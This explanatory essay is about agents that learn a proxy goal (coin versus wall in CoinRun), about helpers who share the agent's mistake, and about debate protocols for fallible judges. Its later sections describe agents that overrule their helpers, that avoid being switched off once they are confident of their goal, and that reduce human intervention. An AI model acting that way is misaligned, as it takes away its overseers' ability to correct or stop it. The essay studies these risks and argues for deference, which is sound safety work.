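A wrong answer does less damage if the agent allows for the chance that the helper shares its mistake. Suppose the agent considers the two possible goals, the coin and the wall, equally likely and thinks there is a 30% chance that the helper shares its proxy. A helper with the proxy always picks the wall, and one without it always picks the intended goal. If the helper picks the coin, the agent can be certain that the coin is the goal. If the helper picks the wall, the probability that the coin is the goal falls from 50% to 23%. If the chance of a shared proxy were 90%, it would fall only to 47%.

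### Choosing whom to ask

A less accurate helper can be the better choice if it shares fewer of the agent's mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent gets 10% of decisions wrong and asks for help on half of its mistakes and 5% of its correct decisions. One helper is wrong on 5% of decisions, but the agent gets all of those wrong too, so r is 50%. Another is wrong on 15% of decisions, whether or not the agent is right. The failure rate is 7.5% with the first helper and 6.4% with the second.

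The ranking reverses if the agent asks about everything, because its failure rate is then the helper's error rate, 5% or 15%. Average accuracy is therefore the right criterion for choosing a helper that makes every decision, while r matters more for one that mainly handles the agent's mistakes.

To estimate r, a designer needs cases the agent got wrong and whose right answers are known. Thirty such cases would usually be enough to tell a helper with an r of 50% from one with an r of 15%. The agent shouldn't choose a helper by how often each one has agreed with it, since that would favor helpers that share its blind spots.

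### Acting when agreement is weak evidence

If no better helper is available, the agent can look for a plan that does reasonably well under every goal it still considers possible. One way is to minimize the largest regret, where regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for a given goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who also used regret in their search for revealing mazes, minimize it over levels rather than goals. They prove that training for the best average reward can produce an agent that pursues the proxy if levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal are rare enough. If an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its result is within that same margin of the best possible on any mix of levels. Like their search, the proof assumes that the reward is correct on the levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal. They suggest that future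 methods could treat the goal as uncertain on those levels.

The invented figures below show how minimizing regret over goals might work. Touching the coin ends the level, so an agent has to touch the wall first to satisfy both goals.

| Plan | Chance of success if the coin is the goal | Chance of success if the wall is the goal | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the wall and stay there | 0% | 90% | 90 points |
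| Go straight for the coin | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| Touch the wall, then return for the coin | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| Stand still | 0% | 0% | 90 points |

The compromise is the safest plan, and the agent can find it without trusting the helper. But this result depends on which goals are on the list. "Reach the wall and never touch a coin on a ledge" also fits every training level, and adding it raises the compromise's largest regret from 15 to 75 points. An agent that guards equally against every conceivable goal may find no good plan, so it has to give less weight to far-fetched goals.

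Suppose instead that a gate closes behind the character at the wall, so running there can't be undone and the compromise is impossible. Waiting makes sense if someone better informed can answer in time. In the document that describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks them to prefer cautious actions in unclear situations, even if the expected result is somewhat worse. It also asks them to raise concerns before starting a task, because a half-finished task can do more harm than either finishing it or never starting.

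Waiting also has risks, because an agent that stands still whenever it has doubts never reaches a coin. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) describes "safety traps", sets of situations in which an assistant can prevent harm forever but cannot safely reach the person's goal.

### A debate that allows for the judge's mistakes

Another approach is to use a procedure that allows for the helper's mistakes. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a claim and break it into questions simple enough for a person to judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a version for a person who is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones.

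Alice argues that the claim is true, and Bob argues that it is false. Bob picks a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change 100 answers. Alice's case depends on the majority among 301 of the answers. If 260 of them support her, Bob would have to change 110 to overturn the majority, so she wins. If only 240 support her, 90 changes are enough, and she loses even if her claim is true.

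This could protect against a shared proxy even if no one identifies it. If the person is wrong only about moved coins, and fewer than 1% of the questions are about them, Bob can rewrite all of those answers. He only needs to know that changing them would defeat Alice, not that they are wrong.

#### One percent of which questions?

Irving points out that it is hard to decide which distribution of questions ε refers to. It could be the questions people normally receive or the questions that trained debaters end up asking, and the two may be very different. People might be wrong on only 0.1% of ordinary questions, but the debaters could steer most of the debate toward those questions.

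If ε refers to ordinary questions, Bob could rewrite nearly every answer that matters, and Alice could not establish even a true claim. If ε refers to the questions debaters ask, the designer can observe the distribution of those questions but has little reason to assume that people answer such strange questions well.

Bob's rule would also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Cliff is asked about each question separately, and a sample is checked to make sure Cliff doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to work out much of the debate in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

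In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that more careful work by larger expert teams could sometimes show how often ordinary answers are wrong. Otherwise, designers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε based on usefulness rather than safety. The first option wouldn't help if the larger team shared the mistake.

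Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments this robust. Suppose the debate is about whether one particular program ever stops running. The relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob may be able to rewrite every one of them. Claims about a single unusual CoinRun level could face the same problem. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple, because tired people make mostly random mistakes while manipulated people make predictable ones.

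#### Arguments that depend on too little

A newer protocol applies a similar idea at each step of a debate. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob can either dispute one of these or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false statement by checking a random paper that she says supports it. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him reject the argument as too sensitive to single errors.

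Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Their proof takes the person's judgments as given. If the person and most of the papers make the same mistake, the argument can look very robust and still be wrong.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has a similar limitation. It suggests making conclusions robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people, but neither would correct a shared belief that the goal is to "go right". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explicitly allows for a person who makes mistakes. Its guarantees depend on limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and each application must supply these limits. A designer would have to show that they hold on levels with moved coins, because an average error rate is weak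 evidence about those levels.

### Should an agent ever overrule its helper?

Suppose the agent is fairly sure that the coin is the goal, but the helper still says "go right". If the agent obeys, it will miss the coin. In Milli and colleagues' model, an agent eventually gains more from acting on its own judgment when the person is less rational, although it takes longer to learn from that person's noisier orders.

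A guide dog may disobey its handler by refusing to step into a crosswalk when it sees a danger that the handler can't. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that AI agents should likewise override some commands when following them would cause harm. In Hornig and Mirsky's model, the assistant can always tell which moves are harmful, and its reward depends only on preventing harm, so it doesn't need to know the person's goal.

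That permission is much narrower than the one the CoinRun agent would need. The dog relies on better information about traffic and leaves the destination to the handler, while the agent would be overruling its helper about the destination.

#### The same permission for an agent with the wrong goal

The main objection is that an agent with the wrong goal would use the same permission to overrule its helper. Suppose the helper knows the goal is to get the coin, but the agent believes the goal is to go right. The agent is just as sure of itself and thinks the helper is mistaken. A rule such as "overrule the helper when you are 95% sure" would apply in both situations, but here it would make the agent ignore the correction it needs.

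If overruling a mistaken helper gains 1 and overruling a correct one loses 50, allowing an agent to overrule its helper does more good than harm only if the agent is right more than 98% of the time it does so. The agent can't establish this from its own confidence, because the agent Carey describes, which had a flipped sign in its reward function, was also sure that the harmful path was best.

Carey therefore prefers safeguards that need only a small, verified part of the system to work correctly. Changing the agent's incentives is less reliable. If the designers offer it a large reward for shutting down, even a correctly working agent will shut down and achieve nothing. If they instead compensate it for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down, the agent will still avoid the situation in which people can shut it down, as long as it gains even slightly by doing so.

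Milli and colleagues also advise caution. They want agents to eventually judge for themselves which orders to follow, but to err on the side of obedience for now, because the agents' models of people will contain mistakes.

### When an unsure agent stops deferring

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to listen, as in the off-switch game. But it may lose that reason once it has learned all it can. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

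Suppose an agent considers three goals equally likely and believes that the person knows the right one. If it acts now on a compromise, it expects a value of 4. If it lets the person switch it off and the person acts alone, it expects 7. With only these options, it would accept being switched off. But it could also watch the person until it knows the goal and then act with its greater abilities, which it expects to be worth 10. So it has a reason to avoid being switched off even before it has learned anything.

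This is good for the person if the true goal is one of the three. If it isn't, the agent will settle on a wrong goal and see no reason to accept correction. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. The AI has a reason to ask about the color because it is unsure which one people prefer, but it has no doubts about the paperclips.

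The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised the objection in response to the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Defenders of that approach reply that the real fault is leaving the true goal off the agent's list of possible goals, and that an agent with the right list would be correct to stop deferring. Critics accept much of this, but conclude that even if an agent is uncertain about its goal, designers still have to do the hard part of making it reliably learn the right one.

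A helper that shares the agent's proxy can cause the same failure even when the true goal is among the goals the agent considers. If the agent treats every "go right" from the helper as independent evidence, its belief that the coin is the goal will shrink towards zero. When someone who knows about the coin objects, the agent may dismiss the objection as a slip. To stay open to correction, the agent has to allow that all its evidence may have come from people or systems with the same misunderstanding.

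*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that regards its goal as settled and believes that human intervention can't correct any of its mistakes. Such an agent gains from making intervention less likely, even if its goal is to benefit people. Clark notes that real uncertainty about the goal can reverse this incentive, and that researchers disagree about how many agents treat their goals as settled.

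### Reporting the doubt without acting on it

As a middle course, the agent can state its doubt, and perhaps decline to continue, without working against the helper. Anthropic compares this role to a conscientious objector's. Its document allows Claude to disagree openly and refuse to take part in something it finds morally abhorrent, but not to lie, sabotage the work or resist being stopped.

Anthropic defends this rule by comparing four cases. If a model has good values, little should be lost if it accepts human control. If it has bad values, accepting control lets people prevent a disaster. A model that rejects control could be catastrophic if its values are bad, and if they are good, its developers were lucky. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be wrong about this and that a fully obedient AI is only as good as the people in charge. The argument also assumes that those people would notice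 a model's bad values, and they may not if they share the mistake behind them.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes letting machines refuse orders only if they can give considered reasons, with people having the last word in at least some situations. Reasons matter because a warning without them may not change the person's decision. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket its operator can't see. Taking an item from the shelf is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is only a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so taking the item seems worth 49 on average, and she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. The robot expects this, and since asking also lowers the payoff, it doesn't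 ask.

If the robot and the operator both understand a question from the robot as a sign of danger, the operator stops the move. She needs to think the chance of danger is only above about 34%, so a warning that is 1.2 times as likely on a broken shelf as on a sound one would be enough. If she had started with a 1% estimate, the warning would have to be about 51 times as likely on a broken shelf. Likewise, a helper that firmly believes in "go right" will probably dismiss a vague warning from the agent.

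The agent could write a more useful report by mentioning the coin on the ledge, explaining that it has only seen coins at the wall, and naming the two goals that fit its training. It should send the report to someone else as well as the helper, and wait for an answer if waiting is safe. Even if the agent then has to follow the helper's advice, a designer can find the unanswered question about the coin in the log.
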